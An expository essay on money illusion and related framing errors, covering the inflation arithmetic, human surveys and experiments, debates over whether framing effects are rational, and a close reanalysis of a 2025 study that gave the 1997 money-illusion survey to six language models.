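# Money Illusion and Other Nominal Framing Errors in Language Model Agents

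## Nominal and real values, and how people confuse them

Money illusion is the tendency to judge an amount of money by its face value instead of by what it buys. A worker who feels richer after a 5% raise in a year when prices rose by 6% is under the illusion. Economists have argued about it since the 1920s, and researchers have measured it in surveys, laboratory games and household accounts. It now matters whether language models show the same tendency, because people ask them for advice about money and have begun to let them spend it.

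People also make two related errors with numbers. Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number shifts someone's estimate or choice towards it. Unit framing means stating the same quantity in different units or currencies, such as 110 cm or 1.1 m, which sometimes changes how people judge it.

### The arithmetic

A nominal value is an amount stated in units of money, with no adjustment for prices. A real value is what that amount buys. To get from the first to the second, one divides by the price level, the average price of a broad basket of goods and services relative to a base year. Inflation is the growth rate of the price level, which gives the formula for growth in real terms:

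real growth = (1 + nominal growth) / (1 + inflation) − 1

Suppose two workers each earn $40,000. The first gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, so the real raise is also 2%. The second gets a 5% raise while prices rise by 4%, so her real raise is 1.05 / 1.04 − 1, or about 0.96%. Her salary goes up by $2,000, but $1,600 of that only covers the higher prices. The first worker's raise is worth about twice as much as the second's, even though it looks less than half as large.

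Many people calculate a real raise by subtracting inflation from the nominal raise (5% − 4% = 1%) instead of dividing (1.05 / 1.04). Subtraction is close enough when inflation is low, but the error grows at higher rates. For a 5% raise with 12% inflation, subtraction gives a real loss of 7%, whereas the correct figure is 6.25%.

The formula also shows how large a loss inflation can hide. When nominal growth is zero, real growth equals −inflation / (1 + inflation), which Stephens and Tyran (2016) use as a break-even point in *Money Illusion and Household Finance*. At 4% inflation it is about −3.8%, and any smaller real loss appears as a nominal gain. They retell a case from the American economist Irving Fisher, who bought a shirt for 150 marks in 1922. The shopkeeper had paid 100 marks for it a year earlier and believed that she had made a profit of 50. Prices had risen by 67% in the meantime,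 so she had lost about 10 marks in real terms.

### Definition and history

Accounts differ on who named money illusion. *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?* (Mees and Franses, 2011) credits John Maynard Keynes in the early 1920s, while others credit Fisher, who published a book about it in 1928. Wassily Leontief defined it precisely in 1936, according to *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (Fehr and Tyran, 2000). By his definition, people are free of money illusion if their supply and demand depend only on relative prices. Such people would buy and sell the same amounts if every price and every income doubled.

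Starting in the 1970s, most economists dropped the idea of money illusion because their models came to assume that people form expectations without systematic mistakes. James Tobin, who thought the illusion was real, said in 1972 that a theorist could commit "no greater crime than to assume money illusion".

A survey by two psychologists and an economist revived the concept of money illusion. Their paper, *Money Illusion* (Shafir, Diamond and Tversky, 1997), defines it as "a bias in the assessment of the real value of economic transactions" that comes from evaluating them in nominal terms. *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione, 2025) quotes the same definition and reports the answers six models gave to the 1997 questions.

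Under this definition, people can take inflation into account and still show money illusion. Shafir and colleagues propose that people often hold a nominal and a real picture of a transaction at the same time, and that the resulting judgment is biased towards the nominal one. As Mees and Franses summarise, they attribute this bias to the nominal figure being salient, easy to gauge, and in many cases a reasonable estimate of real worth.

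Stephens and Tyran turn this into a model with one number per person, a weight ψ between 0 and 1:

judged value = ψ × v(nominal change) + (1 − ψ) × v(real change)

Here v is the value function of prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose an investment loses 3% in real terms. With 2% inflation the owner sees a nominal loss of about 1%, and with 4% inflation a nominal gain of about 1%. Someone with ψ = 0 judges the two cases alike, while someone with ψ = 1 sees a loss in the first and a gain in the second. On this account, most people fall somewhere between. The model suggests measuring the illusion by holding the real change fixed, varying inflation, and checking whether the judgment changes.

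This makes money illusion a framing effect. A frame is one of several ways of describing the same facts. A frame shift is the percentage-point change in how often people choose an option when only the frame changes.

### What surveys of people have found

In 1997, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky surveyed people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, along with Princeton undergraduates. Respondents read short stories about raises, house sales, contracts and shop prices, then made a judgment or a choice. For some stories, separate groups read the same facts with a different question or wording, so any difference between the groups' answers had to come from that change or from chance. Most respondents reasoned in real terms when the question stressed economics and in nominal terms when it was about happiness.

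Mees and Franses repeated the survey in Beijing in 2011 with more than 400 people. Three quarters were economics undergraduates at two leading universities, and the rest were employees of the technology company Alibaba. Mees and Franses translated the questions and changed names, dates and prices to suit the city. The Chinese respondents also showed money illusion. They were often somewhat less prone to it than the Americans on questions about economic success, while on questions about happiness the two samples nearly matched. In the United States, rewording a choice between a fixed price and an indexed contract, whose payment rises and falls with the price level, changed what people chose. This result did not carry over to Beijing, where a fixed price was at least as popular as the indexed one under every wording.

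We can conclude little about the two countries from this, because neither sample represents its population and economics students ought to be good at this kind of question. Mees and Franses also suggest that the Americans may have taken "success" to include how pleased the seller would feel, in which case some of their apparent errors came from interpreting the question differently.

The basic effect has held up in later work. Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated and extended the American study, and FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as successful based on its abstract. For the story about two raises, the effect size was 0.28 in the replication (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.36) and 0.26 in the original, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association between question and answer) to 1. De Moraes Ferreira and colleagues (2024)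 ran a replication on a Brazilian sample and added meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies.

An older study of wages shows how much framing can change people's judgments. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports a telephone survey of randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver. Each respondent heard one of two versions of a story about a company making a small profit in a town with high unemployment. When there was no inflation and the company cut wages by 7%, 62% of 125 respondents called this unfair. Only 22% of 129 respondents said the same when inflation was 12% and the company raised wages by 5%.

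The workers' real loss is nearly the same in the two stories, 7% in the first and 6.25% in the second, and a difference of 0.75 percentage points can hardly account for a frame shift of 40 percentage points. Kahneman and colleagues explain the shift by saying that people compare the new wage with last year's, so a cut counts as a loss and a raise below inflation still counts as a gain. In a 2003 survey cited by Stephens and Tyran, Swedish personnel managers expected the same reaction from their staff. They thought 94% of workers would find a 5% cut without inflation unacceptable, and 50% would find a 5% raise with 10% inflation unacceptable.

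Answers to a telephone survey have no financial consequences, so Stephens and Tyran looked at people's actual savings. They had a broadly representative sample of Danish adults rate house sales under different rates of inflation, computed an index of money illusion for each person, and matched it with official records of wealth. People with above-average illusion held 60% of their wealth in real assets, meaning property and stocks, while the others held 70%. The link remained after controlling for education, income and cognitive ability. They estimate that the portfolios of people with above-average illusion earned 73.3% over ten years in real terms, compared with 83.5% for the others. These are correlations, and the returns are approximations from one snapshot of each person's assets, but we would expect this pattern if people feel safe with a bank balance that never falls in nominal terms.

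More than 60% of participants in the Danish study showed some degree of money illusion, while nearly 81% of an American panel had correctly answered a plain factual question about inflation. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the 1997 finding that people who can adjust for inflation may still not do so when they judge how well someone has done.

### From one person's error to a market

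Economists' standard reply was that even if some people are confused, markets will eliminate the effects of their confusion. Fehr and Tyran tested this claim with a game that 130 University of Zurich students played for money.

In the main version, four people form a group, and each picks a price from 1 to 30 in every period. A player's real earnings depend on her own price, the average price of the other three players, and a money supply that the experimenters set. If all three quantities change by the same factor, real earnings do not change. A player's best price tends to rise with the average of the others, so anyone who expects the others to keep their prices high has a good reason to do the same.

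The money supply was 42 for 20 periods. The average price in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only her own price, was 18. The experimenters then cut the money supply to 14, told everyone, and handed out new earnings tables. This lowered the equilibrium average to 6. Because changing prices was free and everyone knew about the cut, fully rational players who trusted each other to be rational would have moved to the new equilibrium immediately.

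The groups differed in two ways. Some players had tables of real earnings, while others had tables of nominal earnings, which are the real earnings multiplied by the other players' average price. Both tables hold the same information, but players with the nominal table had to divide by that average price to find their real earnings. Some players also faced three computers instead of three people. These players knew that the computers always made the best reply to their price, so they did not have to guess what others would do.

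| Opponents | Earnings table | Players at the new equilibrium in the first period after the cut | Average price above equilibrium in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Real | 100% | 0 |
| Computers | Nominal | 80% | 2.0 |
| People | Real | 35% | 3.1 |
| People | Nominal | 11.5% | 7.1 |

One player in five made errors because of the nominal table when playing against computers. The effect was much larger when people played against each other. Prices stayed measurably above equilibrium for two periods in the groups with real tables and for twelve in the groups with nominal tables. Over the first ten periods, the groups with real tables lost just under 14% of what they could have earned, while those with nominal tables lost 26%.

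Most of these players could do the arithmetic. In the groups with nominal tables, 80% chose exactly the best price given what they expected of the others. They expected the others to adjust their prices slowly, so they adjusted slowly too, which made the expectation true. Slight confusion among a few players, or just the suspicion of it, was enough to delay the whole market's adjustment.

Fehr and Tyran trace the initial confusion to a rule of thumb by which some players take large nominal earnings for large real ones. High prices go with large numbers in the nominal table, so these players are reluctant to lower their prices when the money supply is cut. When it rises, the same rule pushes prices in the right direction and should do little harm. Fehr and Tyran tested a rise with another 96 students, and the journal version of *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001) reports that prices lagged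 far less than after a cut.

Petersen and Winn (2014) dispute this reading in *Does Money Illusion Matter? Comment*. They built on the same design and found no evidence that players prefer high nominal earnings to high real ones. When several prices offered the same maximum real earnings, players did pick the one with the largest nominal figure, but they did so to simplify a hard task. Petersen and Winn attribute most of the delay to the task's difficulty and give money illusion a second-order role. Fehr and Tyran answered in *Does Money Illusion Matter? Reply* (2014) that both sets of data show an important role for the illusion, and that Petersen and Winn had misread the data.

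The difference between the results after cuts and after rises seems to favour Fehr and Tyran, since dividing by a price is equally hard after either. But the objection is fair for any experiment of this kind, because a person who gives up on the calculation and uses the nominal value can look just like a person who mistakes it for the real value.

### Language models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, most of it written by people. A user or another program gives the model text called a prompt, and the model's answer can change when only the wording of the prompt changes. Researchers can therefore give a model the questions from human surveys almost unaltered and compare its answers under different frames, as the psychologists did with people.

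Either result is plausible. Models are trained on textbooks that explain inflation correctly, but also on many pages by people who celebrate a nominal raise or recall what they once paid for a house. Ciganovic and colleagues tested models because text written by people can carry their habits of judgment.

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as buying or investing, rather than only answering questions. The person it acts for is its principal. If a chatbot misjudges a pay offer, the user can still notice the mistake before signing, but an agent with access to a bank account may complete a purchase before its principal has seen the price.

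## When relying on the nominal figure is a mistake

To say that someone shows money illusion, one first has to know how a person without it would have answered. Economists have an exact standard for this. Multiply every price, income, asset and debt by the same positive number, and the best choice should stay the same:

c(kp, km) = c(p, m)

Here p is the list of all prices, m is the money a person has to spend (income plus assets minus debts), and k is the number that multiplies both. The function c gives the best amount of each good for the person to buy at those prices with that money.

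*Consumer Theory* (Levin and Milgrom, 2004) proves that if all prices and a person's budget double, the best basket of goods she can afford stays the same. Every basket costs twice as much, but she has twice as much money, so she can afford exactly the same baskets. Her tastes have not changed either, so the best basket is still the best. For example, a shopper with $60 can buy ten loaves of bread at $3 each and five bags of coffee at $6 each. If she has $120 and the prices are $6 and $12, she can still buy ten loaves and five bags.

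Fehr and Tyran point out that this reasoning assumes a person cares only about real quantities and notices that a proportional change leaves her options unchanged. A shopper who thinks the doubling has made her poorer is mistaken about her options. Someone who enjoys seeing a large bank balance also violates the standard, but it is harder to call him mistaken, since he may know what the balance buys.

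### Debts, taxes and other fixed sums

Inflation rarely changes all amounts in proportion, because laws and contracts fix many of them in nominal terms. Suppose a woman earns $50,000 and owes $100,000 on a loan fixed in dollars. If prices and wages rise by 10%, her pay goes up to $55,000, which buys what $50,000 bought before. She still owes $100,000, but the real value of that debt has fallen to 100,000 / 1.10, or about $90,909. Leaving interest aside, her debt has fallen from 2 years' pay to about 1.8.

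The standard would apply only if her debt had grown to $110,000. It did not, so she is richer and can reasonably spend more. She is also right to look at the nominal sum, because that is what the contract obliges her to repay. She would be wrong to think that prices and wages had risen together and so nothing had changed.

Lenders can make the opposite mistake. In Irving Fisher's account of business cycles, summarised in Howitt's dictionary entry *Money illusion*, lenders save more when the nominal interest rate rises and overlook that inflation has risen by more. If the nominal rate rises from 5% to 8% while inflation rises from 2% to 7%, the real rate falls from 2.9% to 0.9%.

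Don Patinkin's definition of money illusion includes this point. As Spaventa explains it, demand should not respond when prices and a person's money holdings change in the same proportion, but should respond when only one changes. By this definition, a saver who lives off a fixed pile of cash and buys exactly the same goods after prices rise 10% is under the illusion. Van Daal (1978), in *Money Illusion and Aggregation Bias*, also states the standard for prices, income and wealth together. He adds that national consumption data can appear to violate it merely because the data combine many different households.

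Inflation can raise the real tax burden when tax brackets are fixed in nominal terms. Suppose a country taxes income at 20% up to $50,000 and at 40% above that. A worker earning $50,000 keeps $40,000. After prices and wages rise 10%, he earns $55,000, pays $12,000 in tax and keeps $43,000, which buys only what $39,091 bought before. His real wage before tax is the same, but he is 2.3% worse off after tax because the threshold did not move. Similarly, Mees and Franses note that inflation can erode the real value of a minimum wage that the law does not index, and that this can happen even without money illusion if workers have no bargaining power.

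Fixed sums also complicate one question in the 1997 American survey. It asked respondents to imagine that all salaries, benefits and prices had risen by about 25% in six months, including the price of an armchair they had planned to buy and a desk they had planned to sell. By the standard, their plans should not change. But 38% said they were now less likely to buy the armchair, and 43% said they were more likely to sell the desk. Mees and Franses consider this combination the mark of money illusion, because it suggests that people compare the new price with the old one.

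However, the question leaves out savings and debts. Anyone with cash in the bank has lost a fifth of its real value, and a poorer person might well put off buying a chair and sell a desk. Adding that savings and debts had also grown by 25% would rule out this explanation. *A Nickel Ain't Worth a Dime Anymore* argues more broadly that rational theories can also explain much of the evidence for money illusion.

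### Questions about value, choice and other people

The meaning of a nominal answer to a survey question depends on whether the question asks which outcome is worth more, what the respondent would choose, or how other people will feel or act.

A question about value has a right answer, which depends on adjusting for changes in the price level. In the Beijing version of the survey, three men each buy a house for ¥800,000 and sell it a year later. Zhang sells for 23% less than he paid after all prices fall by 25%, Wang sells for 1% less while prices are stable, and Li sells for 23% more after 25% inflation. In real terms, Zhang gained 2.7%, Wang lost 1% and Li lost 1.6%. Yet 48% of the Americans who answered the original version ranked the seller in Li's position first, as did 12% of the Beijing respondents.

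If the question is clearly about real value, one answer based on the nominal figure is enough to show an error. It does not show the cause, since the respondent may just have been careless. Mees and Franses assume that 10% of answers are noise of this kind. Some respondents may also have taken the word "success" in this question to mean more than financial success.

Questions about choice usually have no single right answer, because tastes and attitudes to risk differ. In the contract question, a seller signs a contract today for computers that she will deliver in two years. The computers now cost ¥4,000, and experts consider a 10% rise in all prices as likely as a 30% rise. She can fix the price at ¥4,800 or choose an indexed contract that pays the market price at delivery.

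For simplicity, this example assumes that inflation will be either 10% or 30%. The indexed contract brings in ¥4,000 in today's money either way. The fixed one brings in ¥4,364 if inflation is 10% and ¥3,692 if it is 30%, which averages ¥4,028. A seller who dislikes risk has a reason to choose the indexed contract, while one who only cares about the average should choose the fixed price. A seller who must repay a fixed sum on a loan on the delivery date might also choose the fixed price.

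Researchers therefore can't tell from a single answer whether someone has made a mistake, and have to compare frames instead. When the survey described the contracts in real terms, 19% of the American sellers chose the fixed price, compared with 41% when it described them in nominal terms. The contracts were the same and the groups should have had similar tastes, so this frame shift of 22 percentage points suggests that the wording changed some people's choices. It doesn't show which people chose badly, or under which wording.

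A prediction about other people that relies on the nominal figure can be correct, because those people may be under money illusion themselves. In the story about two raises, 64% of the Americans thought that the woman with a 5% raise and 4% inflation would be happier than the one with a 2% raise and no inflation. They may well have been right, since people in the Canadian telephone survey resented a wage cut far more than an equivalent raise below inflation. Showing that such a prediction is wrong requires data on how workers actually feel, which the inflation formula cannot provide.

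The same holds for actions that depend on a prediction, such as the slow price changes in Fehr and Tyran's game. In a market, changing prices slowly can be reasonable even if no firm has money illusion. It is enough that one group of firms believes that a second group believes that a third group has it.

Ciganovic and colleagues gave language models a survey that mixes all of these questions, so a model's nominal answer is not always a mistake.

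### Anchoring, units, gains and losses

Money illusion overlaps with other errors in judging amounts. They differ in what changes between the two situations that a person judges differently.

| Error | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Money illusion | A worker thinks a 5% raise with 4% inflation is worth more than a 2% raise with none | The price level |
| Anchoring | A buyer offers more for a used bicycle after writing down the number 90 than after writing down 10 | An irrelevant number |
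| Unit framing | A shopper finds 900 cents more expensive than $9 | The unit |
| Gain-loss framing | A customer resents a $5 surcharge for paying by card but does not mind missing a $5 discount for cash | The price that counts as normal |

Unit framing violates the same equation as money illusion. Changing from dollars to cents multiplies every price and income by k = 100, so the best choice stays the same. The lecture notes *Demand Functions* (2022) make this point about cents and euros, and Levin and Milgrom make it about dollars, rupees and yuan. But converting units takes only an exchange rate, while adjusting for inflation requires the price level at both dates, because inflation changes what each dollar buys. A person or model that does one well could still do the other badly.

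Gain-loss framing is harder to separate from money illusion. The two stories in the Canadian survey differed both in the nominal change and in whether the worker's nominal pay fell. A cleaner test would compare a 1% raise without inflation and a 6.05% raise with 5% inflation. Both raises are worth exactly 1% in real terms and neither worker's nominal pay falls, so any preference for the larger raise would have to come from its nominal size.

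### Can a frame carry information?

Comparing frames relies on description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (2025), McKenzie, Sher and colleagues argue that people often have good reason to violate this principle. Gerd Gigerenzer also denies that it is a general norm of rational behaviour in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015).

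Their main argument is that speakers do not choose their words at random. A cup at half its volume is both "half full" and "half empty", but people are more likely to call it "half empty" if it used to be full. Listeners infer this history from the wording. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full, and then had to put one on the edge of the table. Those asked for a "half-empty" cup were more likely to choose the one that had started full.

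Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. On this view, a framing effect is irrational only if the frames are information equivalent.

There is good evidence that such inferences produce some framing effects. In a 2017 study that McKenzie and colleagues describe, people rated a basketball player as more valuable if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". Those who read "made" also tended to guess that typical players score less often. People who knew a lot about basketball, and presumably did not have to guess, showed a much smaller effect, but they showed the usual effect in a question about medicine.

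McKenzie and colleagues also argue that many preferences are incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which she would start to prefer the money. If she takes the hat under one description of the choice and $15 under another, neither choice is worse by her own values. The same could be true of a seller who has no firm view on how much inflation risk to accept.

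The argument has some force when applied to money. An employer who announces a 5% raise without mentioning inflation gives staff a reason to think inflation is low. But we can't use the argument to excuse a wrong answer about value when the question states both the raise and the inflation rate, because there is nothing left to infer. McKenzie and colleagues themselves say that when we know what is in a person's interest, we can ask directly whether a choice was good or bad.

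Even for choices, the information a frame reveals must justify the response to it. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown this for the best-known framing problem, in which people choose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all of them. In their own experiment, 71% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 55% when they were described as deaths. Each version describes both options in the same frame, so it is unclear how the frame could favour one of them. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* offers a different defence, which is that "200 people are saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, and that spelling it out radically changes the effect.

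One could raise a similar objection to the contract question, since only its real frame explains that costs and prices move together, so that an indexed contract keeps real profit steady. But the introduction to both versions says that production costs will rise with other prices. A seller who changes her mind after reading the explanation had probably not worked out what the contracts were worth in real terms, which is the failure the survey was designed to detect, whether or not one calls it irrational.

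Supposedly equivalent prompts for language models need the same scrutiny. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report that 82 models playing a voting game chose the riskier option in 4.3% of trials under one wording and 68.8% under another. But the safer option's guarantee of survival is explicit only in the first wording.

An agent that shops or trades has another reason to be wary of frames, because the seller chooses the wording to make a sale. Inconsistent choices can also cost money even when each is defensible on its own. Suppose an agent holds an indexed contract and pays $10 to swap it for a fixed one after reading a description in nominal terms, then pays $10 to swap back after reading one in real terms. It has the contract it started with, and its principal has lost $20. McKenzie and colleagues concede that inconsistent choices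 can add up to a bad result like this, but they doubt it happens much outside the laboratory, partly because people tend to stick to their earlier arbitrary choices. An agent can do the same only if it has a record of its earlier choices.

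## The money illusion survey given to six language models

In December 2025, Ciganovic and colleagues published what they believe is the first test of money illusion in language models, and no other team appears to have repeated it. They gave the 1997 survey to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, xAI's Grok 4.1, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers used seven problems from the survey. Some have more than one question or wording, which makes twelve scenarios. Each of the six models answered each scenario ten times, giving 60 answers per scenario. The researchers used the free public chat interfaces with default settings, and started a separate chat for each scenario so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They kept the original wording, including names, dollar amounts and dates, but left out some variants that had made little difference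 in 1997. In early trials the models often hedged or avoided a direct answer, so the researchers added an instruction to "answer the question in the requested format".

The table shows all the questions and results. The human figures come from the American survey, except those for the wine question, which come from wine collectors and subscribers to a wine newsletter. According to Mees and Franses, the American groups ranged from 43 people for one of the contract wordings to 431 for the house sales.

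| Question | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two raises: who is doing better in economic terms? | Ann 98%, Barbara 2% | Ann 71%, Barbara 29% |
| Two raises: who is happier? | Ann 47%, Barbara 53% | Ann 36%, Barbara 64% |
| Two raises: who is more likely to leave for another job? | Ann 18%, Barbara 82% | Ann 65%, Barbara 35% |
| House sales: who made the best deal? | Adam 98%, Ben 0%, Carl 2% | Adam 37%, Ben 17%, Carl 48% |
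| Everything costs 25% more: would you now buy the armchair? | More likely 0%, same 67%, less likely 33% | More likely 7%, same 55%, less likely 38% |
| Everything costs 25% more: would you now sell the desk? | More likely 30%, same 65%, less likely 5% | More likely 43%, same 42%, less likely 15% |
| Contract, real frame | Fixed 0%, indexed 100% | Fixed 19%, indexed 81% |
| Contract, nominal frame | Fixed 40%, indexed 60% | Fixed 41%, indexed 59% |
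| Contract, neutral frame | Fixed 28%, indexed 72% | Fixed 46%, indexed 54% |
| Wine bought at $20, now worth $75: what does drinking it cost? | $75 97%, nothing 3% | $75 20%, nothing 30%, feels like saving $55 25%, $20 18%, $20 plus interest 7% |
| Two booksellers: who made the better deal? | Tom 77%, Joe 23% | Tom 87%, Joe 13% |
| Two publishers: which has more morale problems? | Ablex 60%, Booklink 7%, same 33% | Ablex 49%, Booklink 8%, same 43% |
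| Two publishers: which editor with the lower raise is more likely to leave? | Ablex 58%, Booklink 17%, equally likely 25% | Ablex 57%, Booklink 5%, equally likely 38% |

Ciganovic and colleagues conclude that the models mostly reasoned in real terms when a question called for an objective evaluation, and answered more like people when it called for a subjective one. Three results do not fit this pattern. The models gave the textbook answer about the wine even though the question was about a feeling. They agreed with most people about the booksellers even though that question was about profit. When they predicted which of two women would change jobs, they disagreed with most people. Considering what a correct answer to each question would have been is more informative than dividing the questions into objective and subjective ones.

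### Raises, houses, books and wine

In the story about two raises, Ann gets a 2% raise with no inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise with 4% inflation. In 59 of 60 answers, the models correctly named Ann as better off in economic terms.

In the original American version of the house problem, Adam, Ben and Carl each buy a house for $200,000. Dividing each selling price by the change in the price level makes the sales comparable.

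| Seller | Change in all prices | Selling price | Worth in the money of the purchase year | Nominal result | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −25% | $154,000 | $205,333 | −23% | +2.7% |
| Ben | 0% | $198,000 | $198,000 | −1% | −1% |
| Carl | +25% | $246,000 | $196,800 | +23% | −1.6% |

The correct order is therefore Adam, Ben, Carl, and the models gave it in 59 of 60 answers. Only 37% of people put Adam first, and 53% put him last. Ben comes second in both the real and the nominal order, so his place isn't evidence for or against money illusion. The models' percentages show that the one wrong answer put Carl first, Adam second and Ben last. That is neither the real nor the nominal order, so it looks more like a slip than money illusion.

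Both problems give the inflation rate next to each nominal change, so subtracting it gives the right order without any division. Ciganovic and colleagues round Adam's gain and Carl's loss to 2%, which is what subtraction gives. A harder question would compare a 2.5% raise without inflation to a 48% raise with 45% inflation. Subtraction makes the second raise look larger, at 3%, but its real value is about 2.1%.

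The models did much worse on the bookseller question. In it, two stores stock the same edition of Oscar Wilde's collected writings. Store A paid $20 a copy. Store B bought its copies a year later and paid $22 each because of 10% inflation. Tom, who works for Store A, sells 100 copies to a school at $44 each, and Joe, who works for Store B, sells 100 copies to another school at $45 each. In 46 of 60 answers, the models said Tom had made the better deal.

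Whether that is a mistake depends on when the two men sold their books.

| How profit per copy is calculated | Tom | Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal profit | $44 − $20 = $24 | $45 − $22 = $23 |
| Real profit if both sell now, soon after Store B's purchase | $44 − $22 = $22 | $45 − $22 = $23 |
| Real profit if each sells soon after his own store's purchase, a year apart | $24 | $23 / 1.10 = $20.91 |

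If both sales happen now, the $20 Tom's store paid earlier equals $22 in today's money. The two stores then have the same real cost, and Joe did better because he sold the same book for a dollar more. But if Tom sold his copies a year before Joe, Tom is ahead in both nominal and real terms, and choosing him is correct.

In the wording used by Mees and Franses, who adapted the American original for Beijing, both employees have "just sold" their copies, so Joe made the better deal. The summary in the language model study leaves out "just" and mentions Tom's sale before saying that Store B bought its books "one year later", so someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that Tom sold first. The researchers report giving the models the original wording. If they did, 77% of the answers were wrong. Some models may still have misread the order of events, as some people may have done,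 because Tom's sale comes first in the story. Giving both sales the same date would remove this ambiguity.

On the more natural reading, the models made the same mistake as the shopkeeper in Irving Fisher's story, who compared the price of a shirt with what she had paid for it a year earlier. The problem mentions inflation only as the reason for Store B's higher cost, so the models had to notice for themselves that the $20 and the $22 were in dollars of different value. This may be why they failed here and succeeded with the houses. One problem is too little evidence to establish that, but an agent that reads invoices or account statements will often find old and new amounts listed together without an inflation rate.

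The wine question also involves an old purchase price, but the models ignored it. Someone bought a case of 1982 Bordeaux at $20 a bottle, each bottle now sells for about $75 at auction, and the owner drinks one with dinner. Economists would put the cost at $75, because the owner gives up that amount by not selling the bottle. The models chose $75 in 58 of 60 answers and no cost in the other two. People's answers were spread over all five options.

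This result is weak evidence about money illusion. The question includes no inflation rate, and the wine may have become more expensive because good bottles grew scarce. The question is also about how the cost feels to the owner. A collector who says the bottle feels free may still know what it would sell for, and a language model owns no wine to have such feelings about. The answers do show that the models can disregard a historic price when the current one is among the options, which makes their mistake with the books more surprising.

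### Armchairs and contracts

In the armchair and desk questions, the models had to imagine that all prices, salaries and benefits had risen by 25%. They mostly answered that this would not change their plans to buy or sell, and did so more often than people did. The remaining answers leaned toward money illusion, whereas careless answers would have been more evenly balanced. In 20 of 60 answers the models were less likely to buy the armchair, and in none were they more likely to. In 18 they were more likely to sell the desk, and in 3 less likely.

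But the problem leaves out savings and debts, which could justify such answers. A model has no household of its own, so its answer has to rest on assumed finances. The best answer may well be that it depends on what the person owns and owes, but the models were told to use a format that didn't allow this. We therefore cannot tell how many of these answers were errors.

The contract problem is the only one in which the models faced the same choice under different frames. In the American original, the seller is in Singapore, the computers now cost $1,000 each and the fixed price is $1,200. In today's money, the fixed contract is worth $1,091 if inflation is 10% and $923 if it is 30%, while the indexed contract is worth $1,000 in both cases.

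The real frame explains how the indexed contract protects real profit. The nominal frame presents the indexed contract as a departure from getting "$1,200 for sure". The neutral frame only describes the two contracts.

The models chose the indexed contract every time under the real frame and in 60% of answers under the nominal frame, a frame shift of 40 percentage points. The shift for people was 22 points. There are several reasons to doubt that the models were therefore almost twice as easily swayed by the wording.

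The models were at least as likely as people to choose the indexed contract under each of the three frames, so their larger shift is not a sign of worse choices. Their shift is larger only because they always chose that contract under the real frame. If they had chosen it 81% of the time there, as people did, their shift would have been 21 points, almost the same as the human one, but they would have chosen the contract that is safe in real terms less often.

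The difference between the two shifts could also be due to chance. The human figures come from groups of 47 and 49 people, so the 95% confidence interval for their shift is roughly 4 to 39 points. The models' shift is 18 points larger than the human shift. Even if we treat all the models' answers as independent, the 95% interval for this difference is about −3 to 40 points.

Compared with the neutral frame, the real frame raised the share choosing the indexed contract by 28 points among the models and 27 points among people, so explaining real profit had almost the same effect on both. The nominal frame lowered the share by 12 points among the models and raised it by 5 points among people, but both changes are small enough to be chance. There is thus little sign that the nominal wording misled the models. The framing effect came mostly from models choosing the indexed contract more often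 after reading an explanation of its advantage.

Finally, the size of the shift in people varies between groups, so 22 points is not a fixed human baseline. In the American survey's version for buyers, which the language model study left out, 64% chose the indexed contract under the real frame and 49% under the nominal one, a shift of 15 points. In Beijing, sellers chose it less often under the real frame (41%) than under the nominal one (47%). A model could therefore look more or less consistent than people, depending on the comparison group.

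Two details of the prompt add some uncertainty. The computers are due in January 1993, which was in the future for the first respondents but is in the past for a language model. Ciganovic and colleagues saw no sign that this caused trouble, but a model that used its knowledge of Singapore's actual inflation would have been solving a different problem. Their summary also has a 10% decrease in prices where the original has a 10% increase. This is probably a slip in the article, but if the prompt contained it too, the fixed contract would have looked considerably better, since $1,200 would be worth $1,333 after prices fell by 10%.

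Even so, the wording changed some of the answers. The models never chose the fixed contract under the real frame, but chose it 24 times under the nominal one. Each model gave only ten answers per frame, so at least three of the six must have chosen it.

### Predictions about workers

Four of the questions ask for a guess about other people's feelings or behaviour. Two are about Ann and Barbara, and two are about the publishing firms Ablex and Booklink, which each have a dozen editors. In a year without inflation, Ablex gives half its editors a 6% raise and the other half 1%. A year later, when inflation is 9%, Booklink gives half its editors 15% and the other half 10%. In real terms, Booklink's raises are worth 5.5% and 0.9%, almost the same as Ablex's.

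Asked who is happier, the models split about evenly, with 28 answers for Ann and 32 for Barbara. Most people named Barbara, who got the larger nominal raise. People also named Ann as more likely to leave, which is consistent with their first answer. The models named Barbara as more likely to leave in 49 of 60 answers, their largest disagreement with people on any prediction question.

The study's results section classifies this finding as reasoning in real terms, but its conclusion lists it among the cases in which the models resembled people and favoured nominal terms. Only the first description fits the numbers, because Barbara has the smaller real raise.

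The models' two predictions about Barbara are hard to reconcile. No matter how the 60 answers about happiness are paired with the 60 about leaving, Barbara is both the happier of the two and the more likely to quit in at least 21 pairs. A happy employee can accept a better offer, but the question gives no reason to expect this of Barbara in particular. The answers came from separate chats, so no model contradicted itself within a conversation.

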